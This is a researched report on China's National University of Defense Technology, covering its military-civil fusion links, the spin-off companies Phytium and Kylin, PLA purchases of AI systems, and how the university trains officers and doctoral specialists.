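# China's National University of Defense Technology: civilian partners, officer training and US controls

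## The university, military-civil fusion and three views of its role

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) is a university of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Its main campus is in Changsha, Hunan province, and it answers directly to the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party and state body that commands the PLA. Its engineers design supercomputers and weapons technology. It trains officers alongside civilian graduate students, and companies sell technology that came from its laboratories. Governments and researchers disagree about how to interpret this mix of military and civilian work and how other countries should respond.

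### From Harbin to Changsha

The university began in 1953 as the PLA's Military Engineering Academy in Harbin, in north-east China, under the army commander Chen Geng. Soviet advisers helped to set it up. In 1970 the core of the academy moved south to Changsha, while other departments became separate universities. In 1978, with Deng Xiaoping's backing, the Changsha school became NUDT. A military reform in 2017 merged five other PLA colleges into it, whose subjects included electronic warfare, communications, international relations and meteorology. This is why NUDT now has a foreign languages college in Nanjing and an electronic countermeasures college in Hefei.

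NUDT's *2026年博士研究生招生简章* (2025), its October 2025 brochure for doctoral applicants, lists more than 7,000 teaching and research staff, 14 national-level key laboratories, another 11 military key laboratories, and 11 colleges that admit graduate students. The university describes weapons and equipment research as the main line of its scientific work. It lists supercomputers, hypersonic propulsion, laser gyroscopes and key equipment for satellite navigation among its achievements.

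Besides its 11 colleges, NUDT has the 63rd Research Institute, to which some of the supervisors in the brochure belong, and at least one training base for serving troops. *国防科技大学某基地体系培养打仗型专业人才* (Jing and Su, 2026), a report in the military newspaper PLA Daily, described a course at the base on military information networks that had run four times. Trainees from several services worked on more than 60 topics, including the use of AI in command.

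Four colleges do most of the AI work visible in NUDT's brochure. Each admits civilian students (those with no military status) to ordinary engineering subjects and also offers a doctorate in "military AI" (军事智能). The Chinese term literally means "military intelligence", but it refers to AI, not espionage.

| College | AI topics in subjects open to civilian students | Topics in the military AI doctorate |
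|---|---|---|
| Computer | Machine learning, language processing, AI chips, intelligent software | AI for intelligence work and battlefield awareness |
| Electronic Science | Target recognition, analysis of satellite and aerial images | Intelligent sensing and information warfare |
| Intelligence Science | Reinforcement learning, robot swarms, self-driving vehicles | Unmanned combat, precision strike, testing of swarms |
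| Systems Engineering | Command information systems, planning | Decision-making and "algorithm warfare", command and control |

In all four colleges, only military personnel and the PLA's own civilian employees can take the military AI doctorate. However, all 15 of its supervisors in the College of Intelligence Science also supervise in mechanical engineering or control engineering, which both take civilian students. Wang Xiangke, for example, offers swarm intelligence under control engineering and unmanned combat under military AI.

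### Military-civil fusion

Most arguments about NUDT's civilian links concern military-civil fusion, China's policy of joining its civilian and defence economies so that technology, people and money serve both. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the idea to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping introduced "civil-military integration" (军民结合). Deng wanted state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods as well, to help the civilian economy and make the defence sector more efficient. President Hu Jintao introduced the present term, "military-civil fusion" (军民融合), in 2007. English translations often use "civil-military integration" for both terms.

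Xi Jinping announced in March 2015 that the policy of military-civil fusion would become a national strategy, and according to NDU Press (2019), the publishing arm of the US National Defense University, the Politburo ratified the decision a year later. In 2017 the party created a Central Commission for the Development of Military-Civil Fusion, headed by Xi, and wrote the strategy into its own constitution. A strategy outline followed in 2018, but Kania (2023) noted in testimony to a US congressional commission, *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, that the party has never published it in full.

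According to McFaul and colleagues, the policy is mainly meant to let the PLA draw on the technology and resources of the whole economy, and to bring competition into a sluggish defence industry by letting civilian firms bid for military contracts. Xi calls the intended result an "integrated national strategic system and capabilities".

Beijing now uses the term "military-civil fusion" less in public. The Wire China's *China's Military-Civil Defusion* (2024) reported that the phrase had become rarer in major policy documents and that listed companies had begun obscuring the name of a state fund for dual-use (civilian and military) technology. QOSHE's *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a commentary on the five-year plan that China issued in March 2026, argues that Beijing dropped the phrase because it had become an irritant in relations with the United States, but kept the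 strategy. McFaul and colleagues call the reasons unclear but agree that the goals have stayed the same.

China now pursues some of the same ambitions under the name "national strategic integration". Cheung (2025), in *Back to the Future*, describes this as an attempt to build a deeply integrated civil-military system across many economic and technological fields, and judges it opaque and still at an early stage. An analysis in War on the Rocks treats deeper military-civil fusion as one part of this integration and a core task in the next phase of China's military reforms.

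### NUDT and the Seven Sons

Writing on fusion and universities often centres on the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group that includes Beihang University, Harbin Institute of Technology and Beijing Institute of Technology. All seven belong to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, a civilian ministry that oversees the defence industry. NUDT is not part of this group and belongs to the armed forces.

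The Seven Sons are nonetheless close to the military. In *China Defence Universities Tracker*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), Joske (2019) found that about half of their research spending went to defence. More than 10,000 of their graduates joined the defence research sector each year, just under 30 per cent of those who found jobs. Joske thought it more accurate to call them "defence universities" than "civilian universities".

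The difference in command still has practical effects. A civilian university needs official security credentials before it can work on classified weapons projects, and the Seven Sons hold them at the highest level. As far as Joske could tell, military units are not covered by that system but use it to vet the organisations they work with. The Seven Sons also sell to the PLA, and McFaul and colleagues found them among the leading winners of its published AI contracts in 2023 and 2024. NUDT is part of the PLA, so its outside partners are already working with the military, while Beihang's have to ask how much of the university's research goes to the military.

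### The case for restricting NUDT's links

The US Commerce Department and ASPI both regard NUDT as a military unit. They therefore see its civilian links as channels to the PLA and think governments and universities should restrict them. The Commerce Department acted on this view in 2015 by adding NUDT to its Entity List of foreign organisations to which exports of US-controlled goods need a licence.

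Joske sorted Chinese institutions by the risk that a foreign partner's work would serve military or security purposes. The "very high risk" category includes all 52 PLA institutions in the database, 20 civilian universities, 12 defence conglomerates and 8 security or intelligence institutions. ASPI bases these ratings on an institution's proximity to China's military and security apparatus, so a foreign university can treat a PLA partner as high-risk without showing that a particular project has a military use.

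Joske also based the argument on past exchanges, reporting that over 2,500 PLA scientists went to foreign universities in the decade to 2017, some under civilian cover, to learn skills the military could use. Joske accepted that much collaboration with China benefits both sides and that fusion had not abolished the barriers between the military and the rest of Chinese society. Joske therefore proposed specific remedies: tighter export control law, better screening of visa applicants, and contracts that let a university withdraw if research is heading for military use. ASPI has since expanded its tracker, which now covers more than 180 universities, according to its *The 2025 expansion*. *ASPI’s China Defence Universities Tracker*, published in The Strategist, reported that dozens of leading universities had deepened their research ties with state-owned arms makers.

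Officials in the first Trump administration extended this reasoning far beyond military universities. Vice President Mike Pence said that by law, companies in China "must share their technologies with the Chinese military", and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said the same of researchers. If they were right, the distinction between NUDT and an ordinary Chinese company would matter little.

### Doubts about fusion and about broad controls

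Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai wrote the best-known reply to those officials, *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They argued that US officials had mistaken an ambition for an accomplished fact and that fusion, in their words, "remains primarily aspirational". But in a 2021 Defense One article on the same research, they called the concerns about fusion "legitimate" and wrote that Chinese companies had on several occasions acquired sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the military.

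Kania and Laskai read the policy as a sign of weakness. They argue that China's leaders keep pressing for fusion because state-owned arms makers, protected by monopolies, have remained separate from the country's inventive private companies despite forty years of reform. They cited Chinese experts' estimates that only 2 per cent of private high-tech firms did defence work in 2019, mostly in supporting roles, up from less than 1 per cent in 2010. Firms seeking this work may spend as much as a million yuan and several years getting licences. Those with foreign investors are ineligible, and commercial work often pays better.

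Kania and Laskai also found no law that obliges companies to take part in military-civil fusion. Some Americans had cited a clause in the party's constitution, but that document binds party members, and the clause only names fusion in a list of strategies. Kania and Laskai granted that the party-state doesn't need a law to take a technology it wants. But a modern weapon contains tens of thousands of parts from thousands of suppliers, and they doubted that coercion could sustain such a network. Companies also resist. When regulators asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, it handed over paper printouts, which were harder to use than digital files.

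If most Chinese companies are not deeply involved with the military, measures aimed at all of them mostly hit the wrong targets. Kania and Laskai therefore wrote that a ban on all Chinese students, or an indiscriminate separation of the two economies, would be "deeply damaging to American competitiveness". They called for a "highly targeted approach" to the riskiest relationships and to technology transfer itself. They also thought that many of the institutions working with the military were fairly easy to identify, since they often advertise the fact. Their argument is compatible with controls on NUDT, which is openly military, but it is relevant to how far controls should reach into the companies and civilian universities around it.

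Kania's emphasis had shifted by the 2023 testimony. Kania still expected fusion to fall short of the party's aims, but called it a "critical enabler" of China's rise as a military power and warned that it raised the risk of technological surprise. Lee (2025), in *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy*, written for the US Marine Corps University Press, went further, arguing that the strategy had already sped up the PLA's modernisation. Concern about trade-offs has outlasted the doubts about fusion. McFaul and colleagues, who found many newer firms among the PLA's AI suppliers, still warned that security is difficult to balance with the openness that innovation needs.

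### The view of NUDT's leaders

NUDT's leaders, by contrast, think China depends too much on technology that other countries control. Zhang Zhan, the university's political commissar, who represents the Communist Party in its leadership, argued this in May 2026 in Study Times, the newspaper of the Central Party School. In *Military official emphasizes innovation, self-reliance*, Jiang (2026) reported for China Daily that Zhang called for breakthroughs in core technologies that would "fundamentally reverse dependence on others". Zhang described China's position in high technology as severe and complex for both innovation and security.

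Zhang's programme covers AI, quantum information, aerospace and deep-sea exploration, and would speed up the development of university subjects such as integrated circuits and AI. Zhang wants companies to spend more on basic research and to have more influence over major science and technology decisions, including the military's. Zhang also wants education, research and the training of specialists to develop together, and endorsed the new five-year plan's call for advanced industry and new combat capabilities to strengthen each other. This is essentially military-civil fusion, though the phrase does not appear in Jiang's account.

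NUDT's students encounter a similar outlook. In *“时代楷模”王戟同志先进事迹巡回报告综述*, Zhang Lin, Wei Yumeng and Xu Xin (2026) reported for PLA Daily on a lecture tour honouring Wang Ji, an NUDT computer scientist who works on highly reliable software. One of Wang's doctoral students recalled being taught that the final purpose of research is to generate combat power, not to publish papers. Wang told the student that the university's older computer scientists had worked to win glory for the country, that Wang's own generation had worked to catch up with the most advanced, and that the student's generation was to make the country and its military strong.

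### Where the views part

It is an open question whether NUDT's companies and partners actually move AI technology between the military and the market. The Commerce Department and ASPI act on the assumption that links to a military university carry technology to the PLA. Kania and Laskai expect monopolies, licensing rules and commercial self-interest to block much of the transfer between the two sectors, while Zhang wants more of it.

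ASPI and Zhang offer different perspectives on whether NUDT's training gives the military the AI specialists it wants. ASPI lists trained scientists among the benefits the PLA already gets from universities in China and abroad. Zhang describes high-end talent as something China still has to supply and calls for changes in how universities develop it.

The three views differ on whether US export and investment controls that reach NUDT's network are effective. Those who favour restriction expect controls to deny the PLA technology it cannot easily get elsewhere. Kania and Laskai expect broad measures to harm American research and business while missing the transfers that matter. Zhang proposes that China replace the foreign technology it depends on. If it can, controls will become less effective over time.

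## Do NUDT's companies and partners move technology between the military and the market?

The Chinese companies Phytium, which designs processors, and Kylin Software, which makes operating systems, sell technology that began at NUDT. Both belong to China Electronics Corporation, a state-owned conglomerate. Both seek civilian customers, and NUDT has asked suppliers for Phytium and Kylin products. The two companies are the clearest evidence that technology moves between NUDT and the market, although most of that technology is general computing, not AI. There is much less evidence of direct dealings between NUDT and China's leading AI companies.

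### Three kinds of tie

A company may be called "NUDT-linked" because its technology came from NUDT, because NUDT or a state group that works with the military owns or controls it, or because people work for both the company and the university. A company can have one of these ties without the others. For example, a chip first developed in an NUDT laboratory may now belong to owners with no connection to the university, and a company that uses no NUDT technology may employ NUDT professors. Ownership and shared staff matter more than the origin of the first design in judging whether the PLA can draw on a company's current work.

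### Phytium

Phytium takes its Chinese name, 飞腾, from FeiTeng, a processor family that NUDT engineers developed under Professor Xing Zuocheng. According to WikiChip, an online wiki about processors, the first FeiTeng chip used the instruction set (the basic commands a processor understands) of Intel's Itanium, and later ones used that of SPARC, another American design. WikiChip describes Phytium's server chips as based largely on this earlier work.

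The FeiTeng processor and the Kylin operating system moved from laboratory to company in 2014. That October, two projects to commercialise them signed up to a technology park in Binhai, a district of Tianjin. A local newspaper report, reposted by the open-source software project UbuntuKylin, listed Liao Xiangke, the head of NUDT's computer college, and the chief engineer of China Electronics Corporation among those present.

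Accounts of who founded Phytium differ. Phytium's *About Us* page lists China Electronics Corporation, the Binhai government and the Tianjin Advanced Technology Research Institute. Business records cited in a Washington Post investigation, reposted by the University of Colorado (2021), list the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin instead of the institute. Neither source lists NUDT itself as a founder, but the Post described the centre as a laboratory run by NUDT, so if the records are right, the university had at least an indirect part in founding the company. The Post also found that Phytium's ownership had changed over the years and that its shareholders often had links to the PLA.

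Phytium had a large and well-connected parent in China Electronics Corporation. In the EE Times article *China Server Upstart Hits Spotlight*, Merritt (2015) called Phytium a startup inside a giant because the conglomerate employed 70,000 people. Phytium had just presented Mars, a server processor that used the ARM instruction set instead of SPARC, so it was doing more than selling NUDT's older chips under a new name. The university's experience in processor design probably mattered more than any finished product.

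The evidence on people is weaker. Eric Lee, a researcher at the Project 2049 Institute, a think tank near Washington, told the Post that Phytium's executives were "mostly former military officers from NUDT". He was describing the company in 2021 and did not name the executives.

Phytium's chief scientist may also supervise doctoral students at NUDT, which would be a more recent and much closer tie than a staff of former officers. NUDT's 2026 doctoral brochure lists Dou Qiang (窦强) as a supervisor of research on microprocessors and AI. *Xiangjiang Laboratory Releases 10 Technological Innovation Achievements* (2025), a Science and Technology Daily article republished by a Hunan university, names a Professor Dou Qiang as Phytium's chief scientist and deputy director of China Electronics Corporation's science and technology committee. They are probably the same person, because the name and narrow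 field match and the professor was speaking in Changsha, where NUDT is based. But the article doesn't mention an NUDT post and the brochure doesn't mention a company post, so this isn't confirmed.

Phytium has a substantial civilian business. It has sold more than 10 million processors, mostly for important national projects and industries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker Phytium sells over 10 million homegrown CPUs*. By June 2025, Phytium counted more than 7,300 partner organisations and 6,100 types of device using its chips. In July 2024, it exhibited alongside its parent company at a financial industry trade show.

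The Post, citing government records, reported that Phytium's main clients were the Chinese state and military. One user was the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center, which is led by a PLA major general, runs wind tunnels and works on hypersonic weapons. In 2018 and 2019, the centre's scientists published papers describing calculations on a supercomputer with Phytium chips. The papers did not mention weapons, but former US officials and Western analysts connected the machine to hypersonic missiles.

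Alchip, a Taiwanese company, handled the last stage of Phytium's chip design. Its chief financial officer told the Post that Phytium had said its clients were civilians and had signed an agreement that its chips were not for military use. The aerodynamics centre's published papers are hard to reconcile with that. Phytium did not respond to the Post's questions, and the US government put it on the Entity List the same week. Phytium now presents itself as independent of NUDT, according to Tom's Hardware.

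### Kylin

Kylin followed much the same route. According to a summary of a South China Morning Post report in Go Taikonauts (2021), a publication on China's space programme, China Electronics Corporation has said that Chinese military researchers wrote the system's main code. They also used parts of Linux and FreeBSD, two free operating systems that anyone can adapt. The summary doesn't name the researchers' institution, but Liao's presence at the 2014 signing strongly suggests it was NUDT. The university's specialists also had civilian contacts. That August, some of them had joined engineers from Canonical, the British company behind the Ubuntu system, at an evening event that UbuntuKylin hosted.

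In January 2020, the company that grew out of the Tianjin project merged with another software maker, China Standard Software, to form Kylin Software. Both Intel and Kylin Software, in its own manuals, describe the new company as being under China Electronics Corporation. NUDT has continued to research operating systems, and its brochure still lists doctoral topics in the field.

Kylin Software sells to both the military and civilian markets. TechNode's *China releases Linux-based KylinOS V11 to strengthen the nation's OS ecosystem* (2025) reported that the latest version serves government, finance and telecommunications, and has new features for AI and for sharing out computing power. The company also makes a national defence edition of its desktop system. Its user manual, *银河麒麟桌面操作系统(国防版)V10 产品使用说明* (2023), carries a label for centralised purchasing, which suggests that the company expected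 bulk orders, but it does not record who bought the software. Officials confirmed in 2021 that China's space programme uses Kylin.

### NUDT as a customer

In a tender dated 16 April 2026, NUDT sought one Chinese-made server that combined the two products, with a Phytium S5000C-32C processor and support for Kylin. Any bid missing either one would be invalid. NUDT wanted the keyboard, screen and server in a single unit, with a wheeled case, for no more than 98,000 yuan (roughly $14,000). Bidders also had to declare that no foreign investor owned or controlled them.

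The tender shows that a military university was prepared to buy, from commercial suppliers, later versions of technology that its own engineers had probably started. It covers only one server, so it does not show how many such machines NUDT or the wider PLA uses, nor does it show whether anyone won the order. It is also weak evidence about AI, because the specification has a single general-purpose processor and no AI accelerator, the kind of chip that does most of the computation in training large models.

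The ties between the two companies and NUDT compare as follows.

| Company | Technology from NUDT | Ownership or control | People who work for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phytium | Strong evidence: its chips continue the FeiTeng line | China Electronics Corporation; accounts differ on whether an NUDT-run centre was a founder | Probable: Dou Qiang, if the two records describe one person |
| Kylin Software | Strong but indirect evidence: military researchers wrote the main code | China Electronics Corporation, by the company's own account | Historical only: the head of NUDT's computer college attended the 2014 signing |

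In both cases, the technology's origin and the company's ownership are easier to document than who works for both sides today. The technology that moved was a processor line and an operating system. AI software can run on both, and Phytium says it also designs AI processors, but there is little public evidence that NUDT's own AI research has reached the market through either company.

### Supercomputing centres, laboratories and universities

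The National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin brings NUDT's military and commercial partners together. In 2021, it was developing the Tianhe-3 supercomputer with NUDT, Phytium and the aerodynamics centre, according to the Post. The machine was meant to perform a million trillion calculations per second, and Chinese state media said it used Phytium chips. Such a project can move knowledge in several directions. Phytium gets a demanding customer and a chance to prove its designs, while the military partners get a faster computer.

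NUDT's contacts in Hunan are harder to interpret. Seven universities and an alliance of 56 companies helped to build Xiangjiang Laboratory, a civilian AI and computing laboratory in Changsha. Science and Technology Daily reported that the laboratory presented ten new products in January 2025, including a home-service robot and a system for managing several drones at once. Police and border-control agencies already used the drone system. Hunan's public security department and the robot maker Unitree were among those that joined the alliance that day.

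The keynote speakers included Song Junqiang, a senior scientist from NUDT, Dou Qiang of Phytium, NUDT's best-known chip company, and the head of research and development at Unitree, a leading robotics company. Song's research is relevant to the laboratory's work, since NUDT's brochure lists Song as a supervisor in AI. But the article does not say whether NUDT is one of the seven universities, and a speech does not establish that there is a research contract. The speeches show little more than that NUDT, Phytium and Unitree belong to the same professional circle.

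Some of NUDT's partners have been foreign. Press reports in 2019 described AI papers co-written by researchers at NUDT and Microsoft Research Asia, the company's laboratory in Beijing. Joint research can pass on skills and methods even when the results are published. These papers date from a more open period and are not evidence of a current partnership.

### AI companies

The PLA wants commercial AI models. Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and purchasing records and found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of models from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company (Taipei Times, 2025). Only one mentioned Qwen, a rival model from Alibaba. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes PLA requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and the speech-recognition company iFlytek. In August 2025,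 for instance, a PLA unit asked for a DeepSeek system that could translate, answer questions, analyse flight paths and compare images.

These findings concern the PLA in general. Neither Reuters nor McFaul and Bresnick reported a contract between NUDT and a leading AI company. One could still exist, because the PLA keeps many of its purchases secret, and McFaul and Bresnick mostly do not name the units behind the requests they describe.

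A buyer's location can suggest that it is NUDT but doesn't prove it. China:Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* found that DataExa, a smaller AI company whose customers include the PLA, had supplied a training platform based on a large AI model to a customer in Changsha. The article suggested that the customer "might be" NUDT. McFaul and Bresnick cite a request from a military unit in Anhui for a cyber-training system that could work with DeepSeek. NUDT has a college in Anhui's capital, Hefei, but that alone doesn't show that the request came from NUDT.

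NUDT researchers have studied DeepSeek's models. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* cites tests from NUDT and related institutes. One paper reported that training took about 40 per cent less energy than for systems in the class of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, with no loss of accuracy. DeepSeek releases its models for anyone to download, so researchers can do this work without a contract, the company's consent or even its knowledge. Ownership records and supplier lists will miss this route from the market to the military.

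### Who sells AI to the PLA

For the largest public study of the PLA's AI suppliers, McFaul and colleagues at Georgetown University collected 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. 1,560 organisations won at least one contract, and 338 won two or more. The researchers used websites and business registrations to sort the repeat winners into state-owned companies, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that report no state ownership. The 243 nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups.

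This is the best evidence against Kania and Laskai's argument that monopolies and licensing rules keep most private companies out of defence work. Two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors were founded after 2010. One of them, Sichuan Tengden, sold a combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force, among the first known sales of a complete military system to the PLA by a company outside state ownership. All three groups won between 61 and 63 per cent of the contracts they bid for, although each notice lists only the three most competitive bids.

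The contract values support the sceptics, because newer companies have entered the market but mostly win small contracts. Among repeat winners, state-owned companies won contracts worth $242.9 million, compared with $100.8 million for nontraditional vendors and $43.4 million for research institutions. The state-owned companies' average contract was worth about $747,000, more than four times the average for the other two groups. China Electronics Technology Group, a defence conglomerate separate from Phytium's parent, won 90 contracts, more than any other state company.

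The line between state and private companies is also less clear than these categories suggest. McFaul and colleagues relied on what companies say about themselves, and they think many of the 243 companies almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state. Sichuan Tengden's founder came from a state aircraft-design institute, and two regional governments invested in the company. The most successful nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, separated from iFlytek in 2021, but its new owners included iFlytek executives.

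McFaul and colleagues studied only public notices, which leave out classified work, and a batch from early 2023 is missing. The contracts with published values total $535.5 million, a tiny part of Chinese military spending. "AI-related" is also a broad label. The keyword search counted any title with the word "server", "software" or "data" as AI-related, though an AI model also assessed each notice and a person settled any disagreement. The study does not show that military-civil fusion caused the pattern. China's technology industry grew quickly over the same years, and many of these companies might have sought military customers anyway.

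Defense One's *The big threat left out of Xi's parade* (2025) cited the study's finding that the US has not sanctioned most of the smaller suppliers, and concluded, more alarmingly, that China was trying to trick foreign customers into strengthening its military. McFaul and colleagues offer no evidence of such a plan.

ASPI's method identifies NUDT easily but is less reliable for civilian universities that sell to the PLA but lack a long military history. Of the 51 universities that won at least two contracts, ASPI rated 29 as high or very high risk and 14 as medium or low, and its tracker did not include the other eight. East China Normal University, which ASPI rated low risk, won five contracts, one of them for software to help unmanned vehicles navigate.

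McFaul and colleagues do not name NUDT among the leading suppliers, and they did not analyse the buyers, so their study cannot show how much AI the university sold or bought. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined demand, using more than 9,000 PLA requests, many of them for small, experimental projects. They found that the PLA particularly wanted bids from companies that had not worked with it before. But they withheld references to the individual requests because the documents are sensitive, so outsiders cannot check whether NUDT issued any of them.

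Phytium and Kylin Software's technology started with military researchers and went to a state conglomerate, which sold it to civilian industries and back to the armed forces. This is closer to the state-led defence economy that Kania and Laskai describe than to young private companies winning military work through the open competition that military-civil fusion is supposed to bring. This arrangement has still put millions of processors on the market.

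## Does NUDT give the military the AI specialists it wants?

NUDT plans to admit more than 2,000 officer cadets a year, and four of its colleges offer a doctorate in military AI. But the public record does not show how many AI specialists it supplies to the armed forces. The university publishes the number of civilians it will admit to each doctoral subject and keeps the military numbers on an internal PLA network.

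| Route | Latest published number | AI content |
|---|---|---|
| School leavers who enter as cadets | 2,177 places in 2026 | No figure |
| Serving officers who return for doctorates | None | Can take the military AI doctorate |
| Civilian graduates who join the PLA to take a doctorate | 50 places for 2026 | 6 places in computer science, none in military AI |
| Civilians with doctorates who join NUDT's staff as officers | 11 posts for 2026–27 | 6 posts accept computer scientists, none names AI |
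| Civilian doctoral students | 764 places for 2026 | 99 places in computer science, none in military AI |

### School leavers

In 2024, NUDT planned to admit 2,448 of the 17,343 school leavers entering 27 military academies, about 14 per cent and the largest share of any academy. For 2026, Liu (2026), in *招2177人！国防科技大学2026年招收普通高中毕业生计划（生长军官本科学员）发布*, reported 2,177 places, 2,013 for men and 164 for women. The national total is about 17,500 places at 22 academies, according to Xinhua's *国防部：2026年全军院校计划招收约1.75万名普通高中毕业生* (2026), so NUDT's share has fallen to about 12 per cent.

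The cut fell entirely on science-stream applicants, whose places dropped from 2,214 to 1,864. Places for arts applicants rose from 234 to 313. The defence ministry's summary of the 2026 plan highlights two NUDT majors that train political officers, Marxist theory and ideological and political education. Emerging technology appears only in one general sentence at the end.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the PLA is training fewer technical officers, because NUDT lost a college in 2025. Its College of Information and Communication, in Wuhan, merged with an army school for communications sergeants to form the Information Support Force Engineering University, which held its founding ceremony that June. The South China Morning Post's *China announces three new military academies* reported that the new university gives the Information Support Force, which runs the PLA's networks, its own channel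 for recruiting school leavers. Some cadets who would once have gone to NUDT probably now go to the new university.

Liu's report divides the places by sex and school stream, not by major, so it is unclear how many of NUDT's cadets will study AI. Cadets in physics, aerospace and atmospheric science also choose their specialism later, after entering a broad group of subjects.

Until 2024, applicants to military academies chose between command places, for future leaders of troops, and technical places, for future officers in research, engineering or teaching. In 2023 the PLA introduced majors that combined the two. The South China Morning Post, citing PLA Daily, reported in *China’s military academies enrol ‘record 17,000 high school graduates’* that the combined majors were a response to an "urgent need for new types of military talent".

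The academies dropped the split between command and non-command places in 2025. In a PLA Daily interview republished by Huanqiu as *2025年军队院校招生政策解读* (2025), an official in the Central Military Commission's training department said that each place now comes with a stated training goal, and that the wider reform is meant to make new officers better suited to their posts. China's state broadcaster gave the example of an applicant who once had to choose the command category and then a coastguard specialism, but now applies to become a junior coastguard commander. The job descriptions therefore still separate commanding from technical work.

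NUDT answers to the Central Military Commission, not to the army, navy or air force, so its graduates can go to any service. This gives the PLA flexibility but makes the graduates hard to track, because no single service's personnel figures would show where NUDT's computer scientists end up.

### Officers who return to study

A serving officer who wants to take a doctorate at NUDT needs permission from the unit that controls the officer's promotions, which reports its decision up the chain to the Central Military Commission's Political Work Department. Applicants must also show academic ability, for example with a published paper, excellent marks or an important part in a major project. According to NUDT's doctoral brochure, anyone currently commanding a company or larger unit meets this academic condition automatically, although individual colleges can ask for more. Commanders can therefore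 meet it without having done any research.

The military AI doctorate is the most specialised programme open to these students. For 2026, the College of Electronic Science offers it only to the PLA's civilian employees, while the other three colleges also take military personnel. The computer college has one supervisor for it and Electronic Science has nine. Officers can also study AI under ordinary computer science, so even a full count of students enrolled in military AI would miss some specialists.

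NUDT directs applicants to the internal network for the military quotas, but another PLA university, Air Force Engineering University, publishes its own. Its *2026年硕士研究生招生简章* (2025), a brochure for master's applicants entering in 2026, gives 432 military places and, as a guide, the previous year's figure of 25 places for civilians without military status. The university normally expects serving officers to have spent at least three years in officer posts by 1 September 2026, but makes exceptions for outstanding candidates.

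An engineering doctorate takes military students four years, with up to one more allowed. An officer who starts in 2026 will usually finish in 2030 or 2031, by which time AI methods will have changed a great deal.

### Civilian graduates who put on a uniform

Civilians can join the PLA when they enter NUDT's doctoral programme. The 2026 brochure lists 50 places for such students, 31 of them in the four colleges that do most of the university's visible AI work. Computer science has six places, and information and communication engineering has seven. Applicants must hold bachelor's and master's degrees in science, engineering or management from leading universities or research institutions, and must have gone straight from one degree to the next.

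The PLA can commission civilians with doctorates as direct-entry officers, who come from civilian universities and don't attend a military academy first. NUDT's direct-entry plan for 2026–27 has 11 posts on its own staff, all for technical officers. Six accept computer scientists, including two at a test and training base in Xi'an. The other five are for specialists in subjects such as quantum electronics, aircraft design, diplomacy, meteorology and Marxist theory. Ten of the 11 posts are open only to men, which rules out many qualified candidates.

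An AI researcher could fill one of the computer science posts, but the posts do not amount to a drive to recruit AI specialists. They are also for teaching and research at NUDT itself. An AI lecturer in Hefei may train many officers over a career but does not relieve a shortage in a missile brigade or on a ship.

### Civilian students

There are 764 places for civilians and 50 for graduates joining the military. Of the civilian places, 487 (64 per cent) are in the four colleges with the most AI work. Civilians cannot take the military AI doctorate, but they can still research AI under computer science, where about 40 of the 57 listed supervisors offer it as a topic. One supervisor offers brain-inspired computing and the use of large AI models to design chips.

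The brochure does not require these students to join the PLA afterwards, but they can. China's National Defence University (2025), a separate PLA institution, invited recent doctoral graduates to apply for officer posts, including candidates who had studied at military academies without military status. That description fits NUDT's civilian students. The number who take this route is not public.

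Civilian students at NUDT may be useful to the military without ever joining it. NUDT asks all doctoral applicants, including civilians, to want to contribute to modernising the country and its armed forces, and tells them they will work on major national research projects. This supports ASPI's view that a civilian at NUDT can still serve the PLA's research. But doing this research does not make a civilian student an AI officer, and adding the 764 places to the military's supply of specialists would greatly overstate that supply.

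### What the PLA is short of

The PLA has plenty of applicants. Nearly 135,000 school leavers applied to military academies in 2025 and 16,900 got in, about one in eight, according to the defence ministry figures in gmt8press' *Ministry of National Defense's message to the new students of military academy* (2025). In July 2026 the ministry said that applications and the quality of new students had both reached record highs, China News Service reported. High youth unemployment may have helped. It was at a record in 2023, when the academies' intake rose by 2,000.

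Official complaints are about officers' abilities. In 2023 PLA Daily described an "urgent need" for new types of military talent, and the 2025 reform was meant to match officers better to their posts. In May 2026 Zhang Zhan, NUDT's political commissar, still treated high-end talent as something China had to supply. None of these statements measures the shortage or shows how much of it concerns AI, but they suggest that the PLA's leaders were dissatisfied with the officers that the academies, including NUDT, were producing.

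Enrolment figures cannot show whether that has changed. A cadet who enters in 2026 must finish a degree, train for a first post and then be assigned to a job that uses the degree. Since 2025, every graduate of a military academy has been able to apply directly for a master's, which should produce better-trained specialists but delays their arrival in units. A newly qualified AI officer then needs suitable data, computers and commanders who know what to ask for. Better evidence would be the number of AI posts in operational units, the share filled by people with relevant training, and how those people perform in exercises, but the PLA publishes none of this.

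Officers are only part of the technical workforce. In 2025 the academies planned to take about 3,000 serving soldiers into officer degree courses and about 14,000 into vocational courses for non-commissioned officers (NCOs), the ranks that include sergeants. *The Technical Backbone*, a study by the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, describes how the PLA is turning its NCOs into technical specialists and recruiting some of them from civilian colleges. If NCOs run and maintain much of the equipment, the PLA may need fewer AI officers than its ambitions imply, but it will need those officers to be good at designing and commanding AI systems.

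### Training abroad and US visas

Foreign universities have trained some of these specialists. Joske's 2018 count for ASPI included more than 2,500 PLA scientists, of whom about 500 went to the United States and a similar number to Britain. Applicants for NUDT's doctorate can still meet its English requirement by having spent more than ten months in an English-speaking country.

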